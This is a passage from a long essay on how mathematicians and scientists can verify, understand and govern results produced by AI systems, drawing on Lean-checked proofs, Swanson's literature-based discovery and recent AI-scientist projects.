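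AI has sped up the first two stages, but verification is fast only when there is a formal proof. Tao mentions a public database of Erdős problems that already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and some submitters admit they are not qualified to do so.

Exposition is slow partly because AI systems explain routine steps at length and hard ones too briefly, as the First Proof referees noticed. Tao expects the systems to improve, but he worries about proofs that are too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of where they had trouble, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can see from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through such papers taught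 him how Bourgain thought.

Acceptance depends on editors and referees, who work mostly without pay or credit, and on other mathematicians finding a use for the result. Authors can encourage acceptance by writing well, but they cannot secure it alone. In the last and slowest stage, mathematicians have to restate the theorem in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connect it to related results. Tao thinks this stage is the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least.

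He predicts that proofs will pile up at every stage after the first. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed under what he calls proof scarcity, and he expects them to cope badly with proof abundance. An early sign came in October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A specialist who needed a month to understand and explain each family would need 31 years for all of them. At a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London later that month, Kevin Buzzard said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, the Hindustan Times reports.

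A long queue of proofs doesn't mean that they are hard to understand. Weinreich points out that even before AI, many good papers were never cited and editors struggled to find a single referee. Tao proposes giving people more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first. Weinreich doubts that checking thousands of machine-written papers will ever seem prestigious, because it sounds boring, and he expects companies to offer machines for that work too. If so, people will willingly read the famous results, but the rest may never be explained, regardless of how difficult they are.

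### What people have learned from three proofs

Mathematicians have made the most progress in understanding the unit-distance disproof. The complete formal version came 37 days after OpenAI's announcement, which Gyevnár and DeDeo date to 20 May. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians have also checked the argument, simplified it and put it in context. The simplification is better evidence of understanding than any number of checks, because simplifying an argument requires seeing which parts are essential.

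Early reactions to the Navier–Stokes proof were much worse. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

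The rewriting began that same month. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give what they call a readable and accessible version of one part of the proof. Roughly, they describe a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point while almost keeping its shape. Whenever the time left before the breakdown falls to a quarter of what it was, the flow becomes half as wide and swirls slightly more than twice as fast, so its speed grows without limit. Earlier theorems severely restrict flows that keep their shape exactly with no outside force, but this flow satisfies the equations only approximately.

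One part of the error fades so quickly as the breakdown approaches that a smooth outside force can make up for it. The other part stays too large for that, so oscillating pulses have to cancel it. The pulses can do this only if the error is related in a certain way to how the flow varies with distance from the axis. Much of Part I designs a flow that meets this condition, and a companion paper adds the pulses.

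Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they help the reader by introducing a simplified linear model that explains the choices in the innermost part of the flow. Another September paper, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), gives physical names to the quantities in the construction and uses the same variables to re-examine an older exact solution. Connecting the proof to something people already knew is a small step towards Tao's last stage.

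So people can already say how the proof works in outline, which is more than Maynard could extract in September. The details are harder to follow. Part I of Lei and Ren's version has at least 179 pages, more than OpenAI's entire paper, and covers only one part of the argument. Lei and Ren based their version on OpenAI's paper, whose arguments differ in places from the ones Lean checked, so readers have to judge the new version by its own calculations, which Lei and Ren write out.

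The Yang–Mills proof is the hardest of the three to assess. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the prose proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October. On 10 November the five physicists on the committee said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal version corresponded to the problem, and they published about a million lines of Lean. They were still withholding the prose proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

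Woit reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the Lean code and publishing them. A physicist could not have found out in that time whether the explanations were any good. The committee later released the original manuscript too. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose, and he calls its assessments of the related results about quarks highly incomplete.

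The outside groups wrote their first explanations before they could see OpenAI's, so anyone can now compare the two sets. If they describe the same strategy, that is some evidence that they describe what is in the code. It is not conclusive, because the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the agents may have known his papers. Edward Witten told Mint's reporter that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, physicists already know the main strategy but don't understand how the details fit together.

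### Whether to trust an explanation that a machine wrote

AI systems can also write explanations of short results. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. Weinreich recounts how an AI model called Fable refuted it in three or more dimensions. People can easily verify the counterexample by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao published a "digestion" of it on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts an AI had generated. For Weinreich, this points to a future in which mathematicians resemble his chess novice, who only passes on the grandmasters' moves.

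That seems too harsh. A teacher who learned a proof from a textbook does more than pass it on if she can answer her students' questions about it. Weinreich's case for writing up arguments oneself is stronger, since an explanation can feel clear to someone who could not reconstruct any of it. But this is a reason for people to rewrite machine proofs, as Lei and Ren did, not to think people cannot understand them.

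A more serious worry is that the explanation may be false. Bastounis and colleagues argue that if an AI system translated the Lean proof back into prose, someone would still have to show that the prose faithfully represents the formal proof and that its reasoning matches the original paper. They consider this as hard as translating a whole text faithfully into Lean.

If the explanation is complete enough for the reader to check every step, it is a proof in its own right, and she can ignore whether it matches the code. But nobody will write out every step of a million-line proof in prose, and the reader will assume that Lean has checked whatever is left out. If the explanation describes a different argument from the one in the code, Lean may never have checked the missing steps.

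She can reduce this risk by asking for an explanation that links each claim to a particular line of code. A Lean project called *lgt*, on a version of Yang–Mills theory that replaces space with a grid, includes automatically generated summaries of each definition and theorem, with links to the source. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar tool for authors. The tool lists every assumption of a formal theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks the ones that the paper never states, so an author can confirm the match without reading the Lean proofs. In one paper about causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. Researchers have begun to use a benchmark called *LeanReviewBench* (2026) to test how well systems review the match between Lean projects and the mathematics they formalise.

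Links show that the individual statements match, but an explanation also claims that some steps depend on others. The reader can test such a claim by replacing a lemma's proof with the placeholder "sorry" and having Lean list the axioms behind the main theorem. If the list now includes the placeholder, the proof uses the lemma. Suppose an AI system says that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean controls the pressure with a certain theorem from the literature. OpenAI's paper uses that theorem, but its Lean code does not. A reader who could follow neither argument could still find the mistake by searching the code for the theorem.

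The same method can test the reader's understanding. She can weaken an assumption, predict which step will fail, and run the changed code. If her predictions are repeatedly right, she probably understands something about the proof. If the code fails somewhere she did not expect, either she has misunderstood or the explanation has misled her. A failure does not show that the theorem needs the assumption, because another proof might do without it.

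None of this can show that an explanation picks out the ideas that matter. A summary of every lemma could be accurate and still leave people as confused as Gómez-Serrano was. *From Solvers to Research* distinguishes between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that found it and independently reconstructing the argument. Only the last requires anyone to understand the argument. Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A talk is a better test of understanding than a well-written page because the audience can ask questions that the speaker has not prepared for.

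### What would count in favour of each view

If specialists explain most of the major proofs of 2026 within a few years, the view that people must understand a proof before they can know the theorem will look less threatening. Mathematicians would sometimes have to wait before saying that they know a theorem, but they would lose nothing permanently. Those who count a checked theorem as knowledge could still say that people had known it all along.

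A major result that stayed unexplained after years of effort would be a harder case for both sides. Without that effort, a proof may be unexplained only because nobody has tried to explain it. The Riemann proof will be a good test, since specialists have strong reasons to try. They will need time, though, because mathematicians are still rewriting even the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

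If people fail to understand a machine's proof, it would still matter whether they can use the theorem safely. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* lists a formal proof of a theorem about distances between points that takes some of its lemmas from code OpenAI released. Anyone can use a lemma in Lean without knowing how its proof works. If mathematicians built on an unexplained theorem for decades and hardly ever misapplied it, they could use it in most of the ways they expect to use knowledge, which would favour the view that they know it. The four-colour theorem already gives this view some support, since mathematicians have treated it as settled for years even though every known proof relies on computers.

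The opposite view would gain support if people kept misusing such theorems or could do nothing with them except restate them. It would gain more if people trying to explain a proof found that the formal statement of the theorem was subtly wrong after experts had approved it. By trying to understand the proof, they would have found an error that the checkers could not catch and that careful readers of the definitions had missed, and people who had claimed to know the theorem would have been mistaken.

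## Conclusions drawn from scattered published findings

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. By 1985 medical researchers had published evidence that people with the syndrome often have unusually viscous blood, and that fish oil makes blood less viscous, but nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested it in 1986 after comparing the articles on fish oil with those on Raynaud's, without treating a patient or running an experiment. A clinical trial later supported his suggestion.

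A proof checker can test a conclusion that a machine draws by combining theorems, but no program can test one like Swanson's. His premises might have been wrong, and his conclusion might have been false even if they were right. People can test such a conclusion only by experiment, which is slow and expensive and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Knowledge in print that nobody has

Swanson called what he had found *undiscovered public knowledge*. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished the knowledge in people's minds from the contents of their books and theories, which he called objective knowledge. People invented the whole numbers, for example, but had to discover which are prime, and still haven't discovered everything about primes. Swanson thought the scientific literature was similar. Swanson and Smalheiser write that Popper's world of objective knowledge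 can contain territory that is "subjectively unknown to anyone".

The storekeeper, the factory worker and the toxicologist had distributed knowledge that the cough syrup was dangerous, because each of them knew one of the premises. Undiscovered public knowledge does not require anyone to know the premises. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who build tools for finding connections between published findings, point out that no one alive may have read some articles. If nobody knows the premises, no group has distributed knowledge of the conclusion, but someone could still find the articles in a library and work it out.

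"Knowledge" is too strong a word for a conclusion that nobody has drawn yet, because nobody believes it and it may turn out to be false. Swanson and Smalheiser say that they bring two literatures together to call attention to a possible connection, not to prove one. The connection is a hypothesis until somebody tests it, and *literature-based discovery* is the search for such hypotheses.

Besides undrawn conclusions and the accumulated evidence of weak tests, Davies lists three other forms of undiscovered public knowledge. The literature may contain a refutation that a hypothesis's supporters have not noticed, a solution to one problem that would work for a similar problem elsewhere, or a correlation between factors that nobody has compared.

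Most of the research has been on conclusions that follow from published findings but that no one has drawn. Weak, scattered evidence is harder to use. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of several doctors who each describe a single patient, where the circumstances differ but the outcomes are similar. The reports are not comparable, so the usual statistical methods for pooling trials do not apply, but several independent reports together probably provide some evidence.

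### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's argument had the form "A affects B, and B affects C, so perhaps A affects C". A was fish oil, C was Raynaud's syndrome, and B was a set of changes in the blood and blood vessels, including lower blood viscosity. Researchers studying dietary fats had reported that fish oil causes these changes, while those studying Raynaud's syndrome had reported that such changes help patients.

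The two groups had little reason to read each other's work. Swanson checked the citations and found that neither literature cited the other and that other authors did not cite the two together. This doesn't show that the idea had never occurred to anyone. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this, and claim only that nobody had put the connection on record.

Unlike the cough syrup argument, this one is not a deduction. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to make a difference, or thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's syndrome rather than a cause. Fish oil might also have another effect that makes the condition worse. Swanson and Smalheiser later found a possible example of this last problem with the drug indomethacin. There was already evidence that it protects against Alzheimer's disease, but someone who followed only that evidence would have missed findings about another of its effects,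 which implied that it could worsen patients' confusion.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published the first trial of fish oil for Raynaud's in 1989. They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and tested how they reacted to cold. The patients had either primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, or secondary Raynaud's, which another disease causes. Among those with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first cold test, cold later failed to trigger one in 5 of the 11 taking fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil. The patients with secondary Raynaud's did not improve.

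So Swanson was at least partly right, though the trial was small and a few patients account for the difference. The trial also showed that the benefit depends on the kind of Raynaud's, which he could not have inferred from his premises. It is now the main reason to believe that fish oil helps. The two literatures gave people a reason to run the trial, but they did not need to trust Swanson's way of finding the hypothesis. Similarly, a mathematician need not trust the AI system that found a proof if a checker has accepted it, though a proof checker is far more reliable than a trial with 32 patients.

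### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine, and suggested that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. One connection was that magnesium can inhibit *spreading depression*, a wave of reduced activity moving across the surface of the brain that other researchers thought might play a part in migraine. Another was that researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which others had linked to migraine.

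Each connection holds only if all of its premises are true, but each of the eleven adds support for the conclusion. The connections are probably not independent, though. Spreading depression and epilepsy both involve brain cells that fire too easily, so a mistake about how these cells behave in migraine could undermine both connections.

By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than twelve groups had reported either that people with migraine lacked magnesium or that magnesium helped them. That count is encouraging, but it includes only favourable reports. Two German trials published that year disagreed. One found that attacks became about 42 per cent less frequent with magnesium and 16 per cent less frequent with a placebo, while the other found no benefit.

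### How a program looks for connections

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of the work. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, distinguishes an *open* search, which starts from a disease and looks for something that might affect it, from a *closed* search, which starts from a suspected connection and looks for evidence. An open search goes roughly as follows:

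1. The user chooses a problem, such as migraine, and collects the titles of articles about it from MEDLINE, a large database of medical research.
2. The program lists the words in these titles and removes about 5,000 common or uninformative ones that people have put on a *stoplist*. The remaining words are possible linking terms.
3. It finds other articles that use the linking terms and lists the things they discuss. The user can restrict this list to one category, such as dietary factors or toxins.
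4. It ranks the candidates, for example by how many linking terms each one shares with migraine. The user is mainly interested in those that nobody has connected with migraine before.
5. Someone who knows the subject reads the titles from the two literatures side by side and decides whether any of them suggest a real connection.

The last step requires expertise because the same word can have different meanings. A program that matched the word "depression" would connect articles about waves in the brain with articles about low mood. Later systems replaced words with entries from a medical thesaurus of more than a million concepts, so they could also match different names for the same thing. Bekhuis describes how Weeber and his colleagues used one such system to find published evidence that thalidomide might treat four more diseases, including hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis.

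Another drawback of ranking candidates by the number of shared terms is that a candidate may rank high only because many articles mention it. Aspirin appears in so many articles that it shares terms with almost any disease, so it will tend to rank above a substance that people have hardly studied.

### Too many candidates

A disease with 200 linking terms, each leading to 100 substances, gives 20,000 chains to consider. Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidate hypotheses, of which one in every thousand is true. Even a filter that passes 90 per cent of the true ones and only 5 per cent of the false ones would pass 90 true hypotheses and 4,995 false ones, so less than 2 per cent of what passes would be true.

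The filter has made each surviving candidate about 18 times as likely to be true, but so few candidates were true to begin with that most survivors are still false. Suppose researchers test every survivor with an experiment that detects 80 per cent of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 5 per cent of the other cases. They then repeat the experiment independently for every candidate that tested positive.

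| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the filter | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After one positive experiment | 72 | 250 | 22% |
| After two positive experiments | 58 | 12 | 82% |

Even after more than five thousand experiments, most hypotheses with a positive result are false. A single successful experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for a hypothesis that a machine picked out of 100,000 than for one that researchers already had strong reason to expect. A second filter could be as useful as an experiment if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but two programs that read the same articles are likely to make the same mistakes.

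A proof checker rejects a machine's invalid proofs with little effort, but in medicine each test of a hypothesis costs money, and some false hypotheses pass.

Researchers could improve the odds by proposing safer hypotheses. If one candidate in ten were true, two thirds of those that passed the same filter would be true. But safe hypotheses are often dull. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of inferring from dexamethasone's success against COVID-19 that similar steroids may help too, which is likely to be true but unsurprising. They say that, other things being equal, a hypothesis is less likely to be true the further it departs from what people know. So a program that ranks hypotheses by how surprising they are will usually rank the false ones higher.

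Swanson's success rate is consistent with all this, because he did not start from 100,000 candidates. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* reports that he had Raynaud's syndrome himself, as well as frequent migraines. He was also a lifelong runner with an irregular heartbeat, and he later proposed that endurance sports increase the risk of that condition. He presumably knew which findings about these conditions to take seriously, and a program repeating his searches lacks that knowledge. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main groups in the field over 35 years, and say that some have passed experimental tests. Without knowing how many failed, we can't calculate a success rate for the method.

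### Testing on papers published later

For years, developers tested new systems by checking whether they could rediscover the findings about fish oil and magnesium. This is a weak test, because a developer who knows the right answers can adjust a program until it finds them. Bekhuis suggested giving a program only the literature published up to a cut-off date, say 2005, and then checking whether later research confirmed its hypotheses.

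In 2019 Tshitoyan and his colleagues did this for *thermoelectric* materials, which turn heat into electricity. Their program processed 3.3 million abstracts and represented each word by a list of 200 numbers, so that words appearing in similar contexts had similar lists. It then ranked materials by how similar the lists for their names were to the list for "thermoelectric". The researchers repeated this using only abstracts published before various cut-off dates from 2001 to 2018. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, the program's top 50 materials were eight times as likely as random materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years, and three times as likely as random materials with a suitable electronic structure. The second comparison is fairer, since any specialist would have excluded materials without that structure.

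The result shows that the program could predict what scientists would study, which is different from predicting what is true. Suppose two materials would both make excellent thermoelectrics. One resembles a compound that thirty laboratories are already working on, and someone tests it the following year. The other comes from a field that no thermoelectrics researcher reads, and nobody tests it for forty years. The first counts as a success and the second as a failure, although the second is the kind of connection Swanson was looking for. The test therefore favours hypotheses that people were about to reach anyway. The fish oil hypothesis would also have counted as a failure if nobody had run a trial.

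Tshitoyan and his colleagues also found that a material's rank correlated with its *power factor*, a measure of how well it performs. This evidence depends less on which materials are in fashion. With language models, there is the further problem that a model may have learned from papers published after the cut-off date, in which case it is reproducing a known result instead of predicting one. In a better test, researchers would pick candidates from the top and bottom of a ranking and measure them all, whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

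### AI systems that propose and test hypotheses

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King helped build in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and used the results to revise the probability of each. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself in this way. Recent systems draw on far more knowledge than Adam because they use language models trained on much of the literature, but most rely on people to do the laboratory work.

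Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a problem, and a group of agents proposes hypotheses, criticises them, compares them in a tournament of simulated debates and rewrites the best ones. In one test, it was given the question of how certain pieces of parasitic DNA get into so many species of bacteria, which José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked on for about ten years. The team had found that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, but had not yet published this. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first.

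The answer was hidden, as in the First Proof tests, but Penadés has acknowledged that all the pieces had already been published separately, including an important one in an earlier paper of his own. This makes it a good example of an undrawn conclusion, though Penadés helped by asking the right question.

In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for drugs to treat liver scarring. The co-scientist suggested three kinds of drug, and he chose two more for comparison. Two of the machine's three worked on liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and neither of his did. The comparison was sensible but very small. If two of the five kinds work, someone choosing three at random will include both 30 per cent of the time. A specialist also objected that the successful drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

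Robin, which the research organisation FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also analyses the results of experiments. It worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Based on its reading, it proposed helping retinal cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, and Robin interpreted the data and proposed further experiments. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. Ripasudil worked in cultured cells, but that does not show that it would save anyone's sight. According to Robin's developers, nobody had proposed it for this disease before.

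Kosmos, which the related company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, can work for up to twelve hours on one question. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Outside scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79 per cent of them accurate. The figure was about 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 58 per cent for those that combined findings into an interpretation. Kosmos is thus least reliable at combining findings, which literature-based discovery requires. Even at the overall rate, five statements would all be accurate less than a third of the time if their errors were independent.

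Kosmos's developers and their academic partners credited it with seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings that people had already made but Kosmos had not read, and the developers considered the other four new. As with the co-scientist and Robin, most of the people who judged the results novel had a stake in them. They may well have been right, but it is hard to show that no one has had an idea before, and an outsider has more reason to keep looking for an earlier source.

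Newer systems link the reasoning more closely to the laboratory. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, which proposes drug targets and designs small protein fragments to act on them. Robots make the fragments, robots and people test them, and the results change what the system tries next. After five rounds it had extracted a general rule for designing such fragments. These are again the developers' own claims, though physical measurements at every round provide more chances to catch the system's errors.

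### An enzyme and a dissertation

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats (2026)* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search public DNA databases for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

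One agent noticed a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one of the enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claims to be the first to recognise the larger system, which it calls ART. The system also includes the repeats and a second gene of unknown function.

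Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes the tests. Anthropic's scientists began with data from an experiment published in 2022, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that appears when such a virus infects bacteria. Nobody had examined those data for this system. They showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. This first test fits Swanson's idea well, since the evidence had been public for four years. The scientists then put the repeats into ordinary laboratory bacteria and found small RNAs again.

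They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the finding preliminary but says it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". The experiments so far give little support to that suggestion, but they do support the claim that the repeats exist and that cells copy them into RNA.

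Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he gave Claude unpublished analyses and drafts of his dissertation through a private account. He does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks information might have reached the model in training, but finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge directed the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports his statement that the group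 had studied the system for years. It also reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

If Mestre's account of his own work is right, Claude could not have found that work by searching the literature, because he had not published it. ART could still have counted as undiscovered by Swanson's standard, which depends only on the public record. But Anthropic would not have been the first to discover it, and its announcement would be weaker evidence about whether machines can reach conclusions that people would not.

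The dispute matters less for whether the pattern is real, since anyone can look at the DNA and count the repeats. It would matter more if someone argued that the interpretation must be right because Claude and the Copenhagen group had reached it independently, since there would be only one source if Claude had learned of the system from Mestre. It is also unclear how much Anthropic's staff contributed. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks systems like Claude are good at quickly trying a very large number of unproductive paths. Gowers says something similar about them in mathematics.

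### Validating a conclusion about the world

Validation has to start with the sources. The system should give the passage behind each premise, and someone should read it, since about one in five of Kosmos's statements about the literature was wrong. The conditions under which a finding holds matter as much as the finding. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose storing every claim with those conditions, its source, and whether someone observed it, inferred it or only suggested it. "Fish oil helps people with Raynaud's" would then be stored with a note that the trial found a benefit only in the primary form. Without that note, another machine might use the claim as a premise about patients for whom it is false.

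The next task is to find out which premises depend on each other. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a search tool that gives a connection more weight the more often papers discuss it. This could be misleading, because forty papers may all repeat the result of one experiment from 1974. Someone has to trace the citations back to the researchers who collected data, then check whether any of them used the same patients, samples or equipment. A machine can do much of this tracing, but researchers do not always report in their papers what they shared, so someone may have to write to them and ask.

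Then someone has to test the hypothesis in an experiment, using data that played no part in suggesting it. A pattern that a machine found by searching a database will appear in that database whether or not it appears anywhere else. The experimenters should decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis. They should also test some rival candidates, as Peltz did, because a success means little if a random choice would have done as well. If the machine chose from thousands of candidates, one positive result is not enough, and a different laboratory should repeat the experiment.

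Finally, developers have to report their failures. Yang and colleagues count it as progress when a system shows that an earlier finding does not replicate, and a system that never reported a failed replication would be suspicious. To judge how well Claude picks out promising enzymes, for example, we would need to know what happened to the other nineteen on its list. Suppose a company tests 200 machine-made hypotheses, all of them false, with experiments that give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. On average, ten will appear to be true. If the company publishes only those ten, its machine will seem remarkably good, because readers need the other 190 results to see that chance alone would produce about ten positives.

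## Who decides which machine results are sought, released and accepted

On 1 September 2026, after rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new model to work on all six open ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company's claim that the result "resolves" the prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not said this by early December.

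People had to decide which question to give the machine, when and how to publish the answer, and when to treat it as established. These decisions are separate. A company may have every right to look for a proof but still publish it badly, and mathematicians may accept a proof they wish nobody had looked for.

At present, anyone who pays for a public model can choose the questions it is given, but the company chooses them for an unreleased model. The company also decides what to publish, unless it hands the result to someone else. Journals, prize committees and the mathematicians who use a result in their own work decide whether to accept it. Many mathematicians also want a say in what is published, and some want companies to stop choosing these questions at all.

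### Helpers with a jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) imagines a group of helpers assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. The best method is for them to work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see which steps have become possible. If each took a share of the pieces and worked alone, they would get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any share would fit together. A supervisor who told everyone what to do next would only hinder them. Polanyi thought scientists cooperate in the same way, each choosing a problem that suits her abilities and adjusting her choice to what others have just published.

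On this view, nobody should assign the questions. For example, a committee of specialists who believed Erdős's conjecture on the unit-distance problem would probably not have paid for the long search that found a counterexample.

In Polanyi's account, individual scientists choose their own questions but decide together what to accept. He thought journals had to turn away cranks and bunglers or be swamped by them, and that scientists should judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, made up of her own field and those close to it, but these parts overlap and together cover the whole of science.

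Polanyi's argument for his republic assumes that investigators can see one another's work. An AI company with an unreleased model does not meet this condition, even if it presents itself as one more investigator. It can see everything that mathematicians publish, while they cannot see what the model has solved until the company announces it. Someone could spend a year on a problem that a private model has already solved. Polanyi also relies on scientists with overlapping neighbourhoods of expertise to judge one another's work, which they cannot do when nobody understands a proof. A checker can replace his test of plausibility, but not his tests of value and originality.

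### What the owner of the machine can claim

Nobody owns the Riemann Hypothesis, so a retired engineer may work on it without asking permission, and it is hard to see why a company should need permission just because it has better equipment. The company also pays for the work. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, and a company could reasonably refuse to spend that much on questions other people choose. If it held back, a rival might do the work anyway.

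This is a good argument for letting companies look for answers. It is a weaker argument for letting them announce the answers however they like, since a careless announcement makes work for other people. It doesn't justify letting them decide whether the answers are accepted. The owner of a telescope may point it wherever she wants, but other astronomers will judge for themselves whether the planet she reports exists.

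Owners may also choose questions for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said it released the Navier–Stokes result to report on the progress of its AI. Weinreich suggests that companies went to mathematics first because it is known for being incredibly difficult, so a machine that can do it seems omnipotent, and because a theorem has no immediate monetary value, so a company can give it away without losing profits. If he is right, companies should prefer problems that the public has heard of. But OpenAI's October release covered 372 families of results, most of which the public had presumably never heard of, so fame cannot have been the only reason.

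People sometimes leave part of the choice to the machine. When Gyevnár and DeDeo told AI agents to take the next step in a Lean project, the agents avoided theorems with surprising statements more than people did. The researchers measured surprise by how low a probability a language model assigned to the wording. The agents also tended to rewrite surprising proofs in a more predictable form. A project that relied on such agents might neglect surprising theorems without anyone having decided that it should.

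### The discipline's claim

Gamburd points out that publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify the people who had contributed to it, and show that somebody understood it. A company can now announce a result and leave the rest to others. In an August 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the mathematician David Bessis imagined someone announcing a big proof in a casual tweet, and asked what incentive anyone would have "to sort out the mess". Mathematicians do most of this sorting out, and they wrote the literature that the models learned from, so they can claim a say in how companies publish, even if they have no claim on the companies' computers.

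Mathematicians also have to worry about what happens if the rules break down. In the sixteenth century, they protected their results by hiding them, and Tartaglia told Cardano how to solve cubic equations only after Cardano swore to keep the method secret. Gamburd fears that mathematicians will start hiding their results again. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI denied having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A cautious mathematician might respond by keeping her best ideas out of such products, or by not sharing them at all.

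Mathematicians had begun to organise before that dispute. About sixty people, including philosophers, historians and computer scientists, met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of sixteen spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A member of the group, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Scientific American that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide body for mathematics, endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by the end of August.

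The working group starts from five values:

1. Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also show why their conclusions are true.
2. Particular authors take credit for a result and are responsible for its correctness.
3. Anyone with enough skill can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
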